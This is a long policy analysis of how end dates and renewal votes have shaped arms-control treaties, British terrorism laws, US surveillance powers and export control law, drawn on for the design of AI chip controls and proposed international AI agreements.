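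Over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones have end dates, according to Koremenos's *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of a 2016 book about the sample. A later chapter, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016), reports withdrawal clauses in 70% of the agreements and escape clauses in 19%. Only 13 of the 234 agreements have none of these provisions. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found that end dates are more common when states are uncertain how an agreement will work out.

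These figures make cooperation look more temporary than it is, because a treaty's end date is often just the next occasion to change its terms. The United States and Taiwan, for example, concluded four food-aid agreements between 1957 and 1967, changing the products and quantities each time. Koremenos would count these as four finite agreements, although the two governments were cooperating throughout.

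End dates may also speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in another random sample, agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. This fits Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for longer. But states may also choose permanent agreements for subjects that are harder to negotiate anyway.

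Koremenos argues that when uncertainty is high, states often find cooperation too risky without an end date. A sample of concluded agreements can't prove this, because it leaves out talks that collapsed over permanence or over an end date. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is unusually helpful evidence because its drafters first proposed a permanent version, and the archives record how other governments reacted.

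### The compromise of 1968

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the five states that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them but must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty, and their joint draft of August 1967 gave it an unlimited term.

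Italy objected to a permanent treaty in Geneva in October 1967. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting* (1967) quotes the Italian delegate as saying that "it is not the lot of man to pledge eternity". He feared that a treaty that could not adjust to new technology would become an "iron corset" and burst. Switzerland added that states without nuclear weapons could not bind themselves forever if the nuclear powers failed to make progress on disarmament.

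Some objectors also wanted to keep a nuclear option open. US Embassy Bonn (1967) told Washington that West German chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger opposed an unlimited term. An American document published by the National Security Archive attributes his opposition to reluctance to give up atomic weapons "for all time" while the Soviet Union was blocking German reunification. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) write that West Germany and Italy also wanted to preserve the possibility of a joint European nuclear force. A state that asks for an end date in a chip agreement might likewise be worried about changing technology or planning to build what the agreement forbids.

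The American negotiator William Foster preferred an unlimited term because he thought a deadline would encourage states to consider acquiring nuclear weapons as soon as it passed. Canada similarly argued that a treaty with a fixed term might fall apart when the term ended, according to Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the talks and published a history of them in 1980. In the formal models, an AI agreement with a known end date carries the same danger.

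An official American history of the talks, which the U.S. Department of State (2018) declassified, explains how the two sides arrived at 25 years. Italy wanted 15, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought the Soviet Union would probably not accept less than 25. The American delegation sketched two compromises. Under the first, a conference would meet after 25 years and decide by majority vote whether members could leave. Under the second, each member could decide for itself after hearing the conference's discussion. The Americans proposed the second to the Soviets in December 1967.

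The final text gave the objectors less than that. Under Article X, a conference would meet after 25 years to decide, by a majority of members, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Members got no special right to leave at that point. Italy tried again to add one, but Canada objected that states leaving this way would not have to explain themselves to the UN Security Council. Members could still withdraw at any time on three months' notice if they decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised their "supreme interests".

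It was unclear whether the treaty could end after 25 years. A Soviet diplomat had asked what would happen if the conference failed to reach a decision, and the American delegation wanted to reply that the treaty would continue. In *The Duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1989), Thomas Graham reached the same conclusion about the final text. Graham was the chief lawyer of the US arms control agency, so he had an interest in this reading, but Egypt had accepted the clause on the same understanding. On this reading, a majority could choose only the length of the extension. Graham admitted that a one-week extension would be technically legal, though contrary to the spirit of the clause.

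Other governments described the clause differently. In 1988, India's prime minister and Nigeria's representative both told the United Nations that the treaty would expire in 1995. India had never joined, but Nigeria was a member. A chip treaty could avoid this confusion by stating in one sentence what happens if the members cannot agree.

### Whether the 25-year term won members

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a permanent treaty but gave that up, probably because they thought insisting on it would keep some countries from joining. The American delegation expected that a right to leave after 25 years would win support in West Germany, Italy and possibly Japan. This is better evidence than Koremenos's statistics because it shows negotiators changing the treaty's duration in response to particular objections.

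The change to a 25-year term removed only one objection among several, so it is harder to show that it led any state to join the treaty. According to the *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2019), West Germany and Japan had both joined by 1977. But Shaker attributes the delay in Western Europe mainly to fears of industrial espionage and economic competition. These states could join once Euratom, the European nuclear energy body, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had agreed on how to carry out inspections. West Germany had also obtained a written American assurance about nuclear fuel supplies.

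The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year limit did not win over states that objected to the bargain itself. Brazil and India argued that 25 years would legitimise the growth of the existing arsenals and was therefore too long. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. A country that rejects foreign control over its chips on principle would probably also reject a five-year agreement.

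### What non-nuclear states gave up in 1995

By the time the conference met in April 1995, many developing countries were disappointed with progress on disarmament. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) reports that they feared an indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their weapons forever without being held accountable. Fixed periods would have given these countries regular occasions to demand more progress. South Africa had earlier explored support for rolling 25-year extensions, but too few other non-aligned states backed the idea.

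Canada meanwhile collected signatures for an indefinite extension. By the third week it had at least 90, more than half the members, the Acronym Institute reported. The supporters could now have won a vote, but they wanted to avoid one, because a treaty that a large minority had opposed would have been weaker. This gave the other states some bargaining power, and Indonesia and South Africa used it to negotiate a package:

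- Members would hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings beforehand.
- They would measure progress against a set of principles, which included finishing a treaty to ban nuclear tests by 1996, negotiating a ban on producing material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals.
- The treaty would continue indefinitely.
- A separate resolution endorsed a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The Acronym Institute described it as a watered-down version of a draft by 14 Arab states.

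A Canadian ambassador called the aim "permanence with accountability". The conference adopted the package without a vote. Many non-nuclear states had high hopes for the test ban, which was already being negotiated (Selezneva, 2025).

The extension took effect at once and is hard to reverse, whereas the disarmament commitments made in exchange depended on what the nuclear powers did later. Many states have argued that the extension was conditional on the other decisions, but the nuclear powers and their allies prefer to treat each decision as independent. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it. They have not produced a ban on making weapons material.

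The review conferences have not made up for this. Members agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a longer action plan in 2010. But *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) points out that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each ended in deadlock over a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran. That November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found that members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. When a review conference fails, the treaty continues, so the nuclear powers lose little.

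Non-nuclear states may have given up less than this suggests. They would have struggled to carry out a threat to let the treaty lapse, because many of them would then have had to worry about their neighbours' nuclear programmes. American and Russian arsenals also shrank a great deal after the Cold War. But with rolling terms, the nuclear powers would have faced another decision in 2020 and would have had some reason to have achievements to show by then.

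States that accept a trial period for chip controls could protect themselves better by asking for the promised benefits, such as access to advanced models, before they vote to make the controls permanent. They could also agree at the start that the controls will revert to fixed terms if the benefits stop.

Members of the NPT kept their right to withdraw. American officials worried from the beginning that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then leave and quickly build a bomb, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

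### Iran and the staged end dates

In July 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The obligations had different end dates.

| Obligation | Duration |
|---|---|
| Limit on the number of centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Cap on enrichment at 3.67% and on the uranium stockpile at 300 kg | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years |
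| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |
| Promise never to seek nuclear weapons | No end date |

Iran would not accept being treated worse than other NPT members forever. The staged dates let it expect normal treatment eventually, while the other governments got their strictest limits for the years they worried about most. The parties probably could not have reached an agreement without a similar arrangement.

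Opponents of the Iran nuclear deal attacked its end dates before the deal was finished. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the US Congress in March 2015 that the main restrictions would expire in about a decade. President Obama conceded the following month that after about 13 years Iran might need almost no time to produce enough material for a bomb. When President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, he called the sunset provisions unacceptable, though he also objected that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

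Iran began to exceed the 2015 nuclear deal's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The restrictions on enrichment had collapsed before any of them was due to end. Critics would have found it harder to attack a permanent deal as temporary, but an American president could have left it just as easily.

One deadline that did matter in 2025 was 18 October, when the Iran deal's "snapback" procedure was due to expire. Under snapback, any remaining participant could complain that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the default was for sanctions to return. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks and cooperated with inspectors.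 When that failed, they triggered snapback in late August, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful and treated the UN resolution behind the deal as having expired in October.

The European governments had to choose between using the power and losing it. An official with an expiring power over chips could face the same choice, and might disable a customer's chips in the last month rather than risk needing the power after it is gone.

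### Two treaties that expired and two that states left

American and Russian nuclear treaties allow a rough comparison between fixed and unlimited durations. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START and New START limited long-range nuclear forces.

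| Treaty | Term | How it ended | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 | Almost 30 years |
| INF | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2019 | 31 years |
| START | 15 years, renewable | Expired in 2009 | 15 years |
| New START | 10 years, with one extension of up to 5 | Expired in 2026 | 15 years |

The unlimited treaties lasted about twice as long, but four treaties between the same two countries can't show that the lack of an end date was the reason. According to the United States, the INF Treaty had stopped working before it ended because Russia had deployed a banned missile. Russia denied this. The ABM Treaty shows the weakness of unlimited terms more clearly. President George W. Bush wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited, so he gave six months' notice and withdrew, without accusing Russia of cheating.

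When a treaty has no end date, the side that wants to end it has to act. To leave the ABM or INF treaty, a president had to announce the decision and name the extraordinary events that justified it. START, which had an end date, expired because the two governments had not finished its replacement. American inspectors then lost access to Russian nuclear bases for more than a year, until New START entered into force. *(Re)discovering the continent* reports that some experts thought they had lost "the holy grail".

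New START shows how little flexibility a fixed term may leave. The United States and Russia used the only extension the treaty allowed in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the weapons limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to keep to those limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension.

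New START was already weakened before it expired in February 2026. Its inspections had been suspended for almost six years, and even without an end date it might have survived only on paper. But a weakened treaty can still be useful, because a government that wants to exceed its limits has to violate the treaty or withdraw from it. Once New START expired, the United States and Russia could add warheads without doing either.

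### How proposed AI agreements would end

Like the ABM and INF treaties, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has an unlimited term and a right to withdraw. Its halt on developing superintelligence does not end automatically once developers can build it safely, so on paper the agreement has no end date and no condition that would end it.

The agreement's right of withdrawal is much narrower than it appears. A departing state would have to give a year's notice and spend that year helping inspectors confirm that it could not build the forbidden systems after it left. If the inspectors did their job, a state could not do what the United States did with the ABM Treaty, which it left to build what the treaty prohibited. This restriction makes sense if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, but a government that signed because of the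 "right to withdraw" might later feel that it had been given very little.

Finke's 2026 proposal is closer to the original NPT, because it starts with an end date and tries to replace it with conditions. States that are behind in AI would have a chance to renegotiate after five years, whereas non-nuclear states had to wait 25. The parties would need to decide in advance whether the limit on training lapses or continues if they have not agreed on conditions by then, since any state that benefits from that default has less reason to compromise.

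Aarne and Petrie's flexHEG agreements set an end date for each ruleset but not for the agreement as a whole. Leaving such an agreement would be harder than leaving an arms treaty. To leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2001, the United States only had to give six months' notice, and its missiles worked without Russian permission. A state that left a flexHEG agreement would still own chips that needed other states' signatures to keep running. Its right to withdraw would be useful only if it included a signed release for those chips, which the other members would have to provide before anyone wanted to leave.

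## Security laws that had to be renewed

A treaty continues only if several governments want it to, but a legislature can renew its own security laws alone. British and American legislators have repeatedly renewed powers they first called temporary. Their record therefore shows more directly than the history of treaties does what happens when officials ask to keep a power that is about to expire.

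### Britain's temporary powers, 1974–2000

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It banned the Irish Republican Army (IRA), allowed ministers to exclude people from Great Britain or Northern Ireland, and gave the police new powers to detain suspects and check travellers. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary, called the powers "unprecedented in peacetime". They would expire after six months unless both Houses of Parliament voted to continue them. From 1976, Parliament voted on them every year.

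None of these votes led to repeal, according to Anderson's *The Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* (2014). Parliament also replaced the whole Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989, each time keeping "Temporary Provisions" in the title. The former minister Lord Shackleton carried out the first outside review in 1978, but under his instructions he had to accept that the country still needed the Act. He won some improvements, such as quarterly statistics on how the police used the powers.

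Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the Act in 1983, complained that the yearly debates were brief and perfunctory, and wrote that the word "temporary" in the title "rings increasingly hollow as the years go by". He suggested that Parliament should have to pass the whole law again every few years instead. The 1984 Act therefore had a five-year limit, but the government kept the yearly votes and added a yearly independent report. The Act also extended some of the powers from Irish to international terrorism.

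The Labour Party, then in opposition, repeatedly voted against renewing the Act. Hansard's *Prevention and Suppression of Terrorism*, the record of the 1996 renewal debate, lists three reasons that Labour's Jack Straw had given: Labour considered exclusion orders a form of internal exile, wanted judges instead of ministers to decide on longer detention, and wanted a general review of terrorism law. Labour lost because a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons. The Act's end date meant that ministers had to win a vote every year, but they could expect to win it.

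The yearly timetable also did not slow the addition of new powers. In April 1996 Parliament let the police search the clothing of people they had stopped at random. Reid (1996) records in *Prevention of Terrorism (Additional Powers) Act 1996* that the Commons began its main debate on the bill at 10.10 pm and had reached the final stage by 1.21 am. The Lords finished with it that afternoon.

One important power, the exclusion order, did end. Viscount Colville, the reviewer at the time, recommended in 1987 that it lapse, but ministers kept it for another decade. The Labour government elected in 1997 dropped it within a year, although Colville's successor, John Rowe, still thought it useful. The renewal date gave the new government a convenient occasion to drop the power, but the change in policy came from the election.

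### Lord Lloyd and the argument for permanent law

In December 1995, during an IRA ceasefire, the government asked the senior judge Lord Lloyd whether Britain would need special terrorism laws if peace in Northern Ireland lasted. His October 1996 report concluded that it would and recommended a permanent law for the whole country. The Conservative Home Secretary, Michael Howard, replied in Hansard's *Anti-terrorist Legislation* that it was too early to decide on such a fundamental change without a lasting peace.

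Lloyd had examined what should happen if the original reason for the powers disappeared, and he found another serious reason to keep them, which was international terrorism. Between 1976 and November 1998 there were 94 incidents of international terrorism in Britain, and the bomb on Pan Am Flight 103 alone killed 270 people. A chip control could also outlast its original purpose. A government might introduce location checks to stop smuggling to one country, make peace with that country, and then keep the checks because of criminals or uncontrolled AI. An end date tied to the original danger would not prevent this unless the law also required new legislation for any new purpose.

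Labour took up Lloyd's proposal in December 1998, when Straw was Home Secretary. The Home Office's *Legislation Against Terrorism* (1998) noted that the "temporary" powers were still in force after 24 years, and that every reviewer had agreed the threat justified renewing them. It accepted that the yearly votes had been useful because they underlined that the powers were exceptional, linked them to the current level of threat and gave Parliament a chance to examine how the police used them. But it argued that renewal no longer reflected reality, because the country would probably need the powers for the foreseeable future, and that permanent law was "the more transparent approach".

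This is very close to the argument for openly permanent chip controls. The main difference is that the Home Office had 25 years of experience to support its forecast, while a government introducing the first chip controls would have almost none. British ministers in 1974 could not honestly have claimed to know that the powers would last until 2000, but by 1998 it was hard to deny that they would.

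The paper said that any extra powers for Northern Ireland should remain temporary and need Parliament's approval each year, because the government hoped and expected that the threat there would fade. Legislators could divide a chip law in the same way, for example with a permanent duty to report large data centres and yearly votes on any limit on training.

The move to permanent law also addressed Labour's old objections. The paper proposed to abolish exclusion orders for good and let judges decide on longer detention, and Lloyd had carried out the general review. Opponents of the 1974 Act thus gained more when it became permanent than in most of the yearly votes, although this was probably due more to the change of government than to permanence.

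In the same paper, the government was more honest about how long the powers would last, but it also proposed widening the law considerably. The new definition of terrorism covered serious violence by domestic groups, including animal rights extremists, and serious disruption such as attacks on computer systems. Statewatch's *UK*, an article on the Lloyd report, had already criticized Lloyd for wanting to make past powers both permanent and stronger.

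Some critics of permanent law did not want the yearly renewal votes back either. Rights and Security International's *Response to Government Consultation Paper on Legislation Against Terrorism* opposed permanent law because the group considered the emergency laws unnecessary, ineffective and contrary to international human rights law. A better renewal timetable would not have answered these objections.

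### What replaced the yearly vote

The Terrorism Act 2000 had no end date, except for a part that applied only to Northern Ireland. Parliament relied instead on yearly reports, published by the government, from the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, an outsider who can read secret documents and question police and intelligence officers. Anderson held the post from 2011, so he had an interest in its reputation when he wrote his history of it.

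The police's power to stop and search people without suspicion is a good test of this system. Each authorisation could last no more than 28 days, but police in London renewed theirs continuously for years. Across Britain, the police used the power more than 250,000 times in the year to March 2009, and about 40% of the people they stopped were not white. Lord Carlile, then the Independent Reviewer, told the police they were overusing it. They eventually responded, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the power in 2010 and the government abolished it. If approvers had to re-sign a flexHEG ruleset every three months, doing so could become just as routine as renewing those authorisations.

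The government loosened several other terrorism powers between 2010 and 2012. Anderson gives most of the credit to the manifestos of the two parties that formed a coalition in 2010 and to the voters they appealed to, though court rulings prompted two of the five main changes. His account is persuasive partly because he could have claimed more credit for reviewers.

Some of the powers that the coalition loosened were temporary. Parliament had started putting end dates on such powers again soon after 2000, and a later UK Government paper discusses detention powers that were due to lapse in November 2006. The police could hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days without charge only because Parliament kept renewing that limit. The coalition let it lapse in January 2011, and the maximum fell back to 14 days. As with exclusion orders, this happened less than a year after a new government took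 office.

Time limits worked better when they applied to individual suspects. Under control orders, ministers could restrict a suspect's movements and contacts without a conviction and renew the restrictions every year. Carlile recommended a two-year maximum, which the government adopted when it replaced control orders in 2011. After two years, ministers could not impose new restrictions unless they had evidence of new terrorist activity. Several people reached the limit in early 2014 and their restrictions ended. They included two men whom the Home Secretary and the High Court believed had plotted to bring down airliners. Parliament raised the maximum to five years in 2021.

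Chip owners might find this kind of limit more useful than a sunset clause in the law itself, because they would not have to wait for a legislature to repeal anything. For example, if a regulator suspected a data centre of breaking the rules and halved its permitted computation, the restriction could end after two years unless the regulator found new evidence.

Replacing the vote with a reviewer also had drawbacks. A vote against renewal would have ended the powers, whereas ministers can ignore a report. Anderson sent the Home Office a 140-page report in June 2012 and received a nine-page reply in March 2013. Ministers also decide whether to reappoint the reviewer. In *Counter terrorism and protecting human rights* (2004), the Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission considered Lloyd's principles for terrorism law too weak and asked for "more effective democratic controls".

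Giving the reviewer stronger legal powers may not solve this. Australia created a similar post in 2010, and anyone who refused to give the holder a document could face six months in prison. In 2013 the holder complained that the government had not responded to any of his 21 recommendations from the previous year. In March 2014 the government introduced a bill to abolish the post, though it later dropped the plan.

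On the other hand, Parliament may not have given up much. Carlile described renewal debates in 2011 as "a bit of a fiction". From 1984 until 2000 Britain had both yearly votes and yearly independent reports, and Parliament still renewed the law every time. A chip regulator could also face yearly votes and reports and keep its powers for decades, unless the reviewer's findings had some automatic effect. For example, the law could end location checks after six months if the reviewer found they had not helped detect any smuggling and the legislature did not vote to continue them.

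### Section 215 of the Patriot Act

In October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act. Section 215 allowed the FBI to ask a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for orders requiring businesses to hand over records and other "tangible things" for terrorism and spying investigations. This provision and 15 others were set to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in March 2006. It gave Section 215 a new end date and allowed businesses to challenge the orders in court.

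Congress then extended Section 215 four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing it. Most Americans did not know that, since May 2006, the court had allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to use Section 215 to collect millions of Americans' phone records in bulk. The government had offered members of Congress classified briefings, but there was no public debate about the programme until the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order in June 2013.

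The next deadline, on 1 June 2015, went very differently. In May a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, and the House of Representatives voted 338 to 88 for a bill to end it. Senate leaders wanted to extend the law unchanged but could not get enough votes. The power lapsed for about a day before Congress passed the House bill, the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection by the government and required officials to ask phone companies for particular records.

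The deadline helped force this reform, because the Senate's leaders could not keep the old law by doing nothing. But the deadlines of 2010 and 2011 had produced no reform. Legislators also needed to know how the government was using the power, which they learned from a leaker. A chip law that requires periodic renewal should therefore also require the regulator to publish, well before each vote, how many chips it has checked or disabled and how it has interpreted its powers.

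Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020 after one more short extension. The House and Senate had passed different versions of a renewal, and President Trump threatened a veto. He was angry in large part about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, which had used a different part of the law. Five years later Congress still had not restored Section 215. The FBI could continue to use it in investigations already under way, but otherwise went back to a narrower, pre-2001 power to obtain records.

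### Section 702 and the lapse of June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies choose the targets, of whom there were about 350,000 in 2025. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in contact with those targets, and the FBI can search these messages without a warrant.

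Section 702 grew out of a temporary law. In August 2007, Congress passed the Protect America Act, which was set to expire after 180 days. It expired in February 2008, and Congress created Section 702 that July. Congress has set a new end date at every renewal since, and changes to the law have usually come with these renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

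Congress renewed Section 702 unchanged in 2012 and placed some limits on FBI searches in January 2018. At the end of 2023 it used the yearly defence bill to extend the power to April 2024, then renewed it for two years with a long list of amendments. Some amendments restricted the power by requiring FBI staff to take yearly training and to get senior approval before searching for politicians or journalists, and by removing agencies' option to collect messages that merely mentioned a target. Others expanded it by letting the government collect information on drug trafficking and require help from many more companies, including any service provider with access to communications equipment, with a few exceptions such as homes and restaurants.

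A renewal deadline gives everyone a chance to change the law, including officials who want more power. Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, counts more than 50 reforms in the 2024 renewal to protect civil liberties and improve the FBI's compliance (*Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*). Goitein (2026), testifying to Congress for the Brennan Center for Justice, objected that the renewal "vastly" expanded the programme's potential reach. Both descriptions have a basis in the law's text.

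FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to figures collected in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 deadline does not explain the whole drop, because the FBI had already adopted the approval procedures that Congress wrote into law. Goitein says the FBI did not track all of its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

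The power was next due to expire on 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes, but Republican rebels in the House defeated both that and a five-year version, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Congress extended the power to 30 April and then to 12 June. The House also passed a three-year renewal with some changes. To get it through, House leaders attached a ban on a central bank digital currency, which CyberScoop reports the Senate's Republican leader would not accept.

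In early June, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block an extension of Section 702, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House then failed to pass another short extension, and the law expired on 12 June. Part of the reason had little to do with surveillance. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) recounts that Democratic support for the law collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily.

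The lapse suggests that officials can't always keep a power they value. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, cites the government's claim that over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on Section 702. The power still expired because the president's supporters could not assemble a majority in either house, a problem British ministers had rarely faced.

But the surveillance did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force continue until they expire, and that companies must still obey instructions issued under them. The court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Section 702 expired before the orders made under it, whereas in the earlier example a five-year rule on location checks expired while the law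 behind it remained in force. A chip law with a similar transition clause could lapse in June and still restrict owners the following March.

After that, if Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could hardly get orders for 350,000 people. Just before the lapse, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. When a law expires, a president can therefore be tempted to act without the legislature, possibly with weaker safeguards than the law had.

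By early December 2026 Congress had not settled the matter. Supporters wanted to put a renewal into the yearly defence bill before the new Congress took office in January. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations urged congressional leaders not to attach the renewal to a bill that members could hardly vote against (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). The end date gave opponents an opportunity, but supporters could still try to choose a more favourable time and bill for the renewal.

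### Counting the outcomes

The table treats a run of short extensions as part of the decision that followed. "Short" here means less than six months.

| Power | Deadline | Outcome | Short extensions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK terrorism powers | Regular votes, 1975–2000 | Renewed every time, but exclusion orders lapsed in 1998 | – |
| | Five-year limit, 1989 | Renewed with reform | – |
| | Terrorism Act 2000 | Made permanent, except for Northern Ireland powers | – |
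| UK 28-day detention | January 2011 | Lapsed | – |
| Section 215 | 2005–06 | Renewed with reform; 14 related provisions made permanent | 2 |
| | 2009–10 | Renewed unchanged | 1 |
| | 2011 | Renewed unchanged | 1 |
| | 2015 | Renewed with reform after lapsing for a day | 0 |
| | 2019–20 | Lapsed | 1 |
| Section 702 | 2012 | Renewed unchanged | 0 |
| | 2017–18 | Renewed with reform | 1 |
| | 2023–24 | Renewed with reform, partly to widen the power | 1 |
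| | 2026 | Lapsed, with collection allowed until March 2027 | 2 |

Even for the two American powers, Sections 215 and 702, the lapse rate depends on what one counts. Two of the nine main decisions (22%) ended in a lasting lapse. Counting the nine short extensions as separate renewals lowers the rate to two in 18, or 11%. Counting by power raises it to 100%, because both eventually lapsed. Including the short extensions also raises the share of renewals without changes, from three in nine to 12 in 18.

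These cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous for being fought over. Few people now discuss the 14 Patriot Act provisions that Congress made permanent in 2006. Laws that expire quietly are also easy to forget. People arguing about sunset clauses seldom mention the earlier temporary law against IRA violence, which Parliament passed in 1939 and let expire in 1953. Adding more well-known examples would not correct this bias. The decisions within each case also aren't independent, because the same committees and agencies return to the same dispute every few years.

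To measure how often security laws with end dates survive, researchers would need to list every such law a legislature passed over, say, thirty years and trace what happened to each, including whether officials moved its power into another law. The Mercatus Center's work on American state sunset reviews comes closer to this than the famous cases do, and it found that most agencies and laws survived review in several states. But states usually apply these reviews to ordinary agencies, and mistakenly closing one is much less frightening than a terrorist attack or an AI disaster, so security powers might survive more often.

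## US export control law and the chip bills of 2025 and 2026

The law behind American chip controls used to be temporary. Starting in 1949, Congress put end dates in its export control statutes, and several times it let one expire without a replacement. Presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force. Congress dropped the end date in 2018, and the chip bills now before it would add to that permanent law.

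### Expiry dates that ended nothing

Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counts four comprehensive laws since 1949 on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The first, the Export Control Act of 1949, continued wartime controls in peacetime. It was due to expire in 1951, but Congress kept extending it for almost two decades. Congress then passed the Export Administration Act of 1969, which was friendlier to trade with communist countries, and a new version in 1979, both of which also had end dates.

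The early deadlines did some good because they gave Congress regular occasions to rewrite the law. But members who wanted to help exporters and members who worried about national security found it increasingly hard to agree. The table lists the gaps that lasted more than a year.

| Main statute not in force | Length | How the gap ended |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984 – July 1985 | 15 months | Congress renewed and amended the 1979 Act |
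| September 1990 – March 1993 | 2½ years | Congress extended the Act to mid-1994 |
| August 1994 – November 2000 | 6 years | Congress extended the Act to August 2001 |
| August 2001 – August 2018 | 17 years | Congress passed a new law |

In the 24 years up to August 2018, the main statute was in force for only about nine months. The rest of the time, presidents kept its rules in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets them regulate trade after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. President Bush's declaration of August 2001 described the threat as foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology, in light of the main statute's expiry. Presidents then renewed the emergency every August.

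Export controls therefore depended on a yearly decision that the president made alone. British ministers, by contrast, had to win a vote in Parliament each year to keep their terrorism powers. The emergency powers also reduced the pressure on Congress to pass a replacement law. The Senate passed one by 85 votes to 14 in September 2001, but the House never did, and exporters noticed little difference. A sunset clause in a chip law would have the same weakness unless the law also stopped the president from using emergency powers to continue the controls.

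### Why Congress removed the end date

Emergency powers were an awkward substitute for a statute. The maximum fines were lower than under the expired Act until Congress raised them in 2007. Commerce Department investigators lost some of their police powers and needed the US Marshals Service to deputise them. The government also had to defend lawsuits from people seeking export licensing records, who argued that the Act's confidentiality clause had expired with the rest of it. The government won those cases.

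By 2018 many members of Congress feared that Chinese companies were acquiring sensitive American technology, and they wanted the government to control new technologies before they spread. Congress included the Export Control Reform Act in that year's defence bill and gave it no end date. Its supporters wanted a permanent statute for controls that had become permanent in practice. The British Home Office made a similar case for a permanent terrorism law in 1998.

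The reform kept a few sections of the 1979 Act on sanctions against foreigners who help to spread missiles and chemical or biological weapons. To keep those sections in force, presidents went on renewing the 2001 emergency for years after the problem that prompted it had ended.

When Congress made export control law permanent in 2018, it mostly kept the existing safeguards, whereas Britain strengthened some of its safeguards when it made its terrorism law permanent. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires American agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before finishing it. It also lets people ask a court to strike down a decision that is arbitrary or badly reasoned. Section 1762 of the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from both the comment process and this court review. The 1979 Act, which had an end date, contained a very similar exemption, and Congress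 carried it over into the permanent law.

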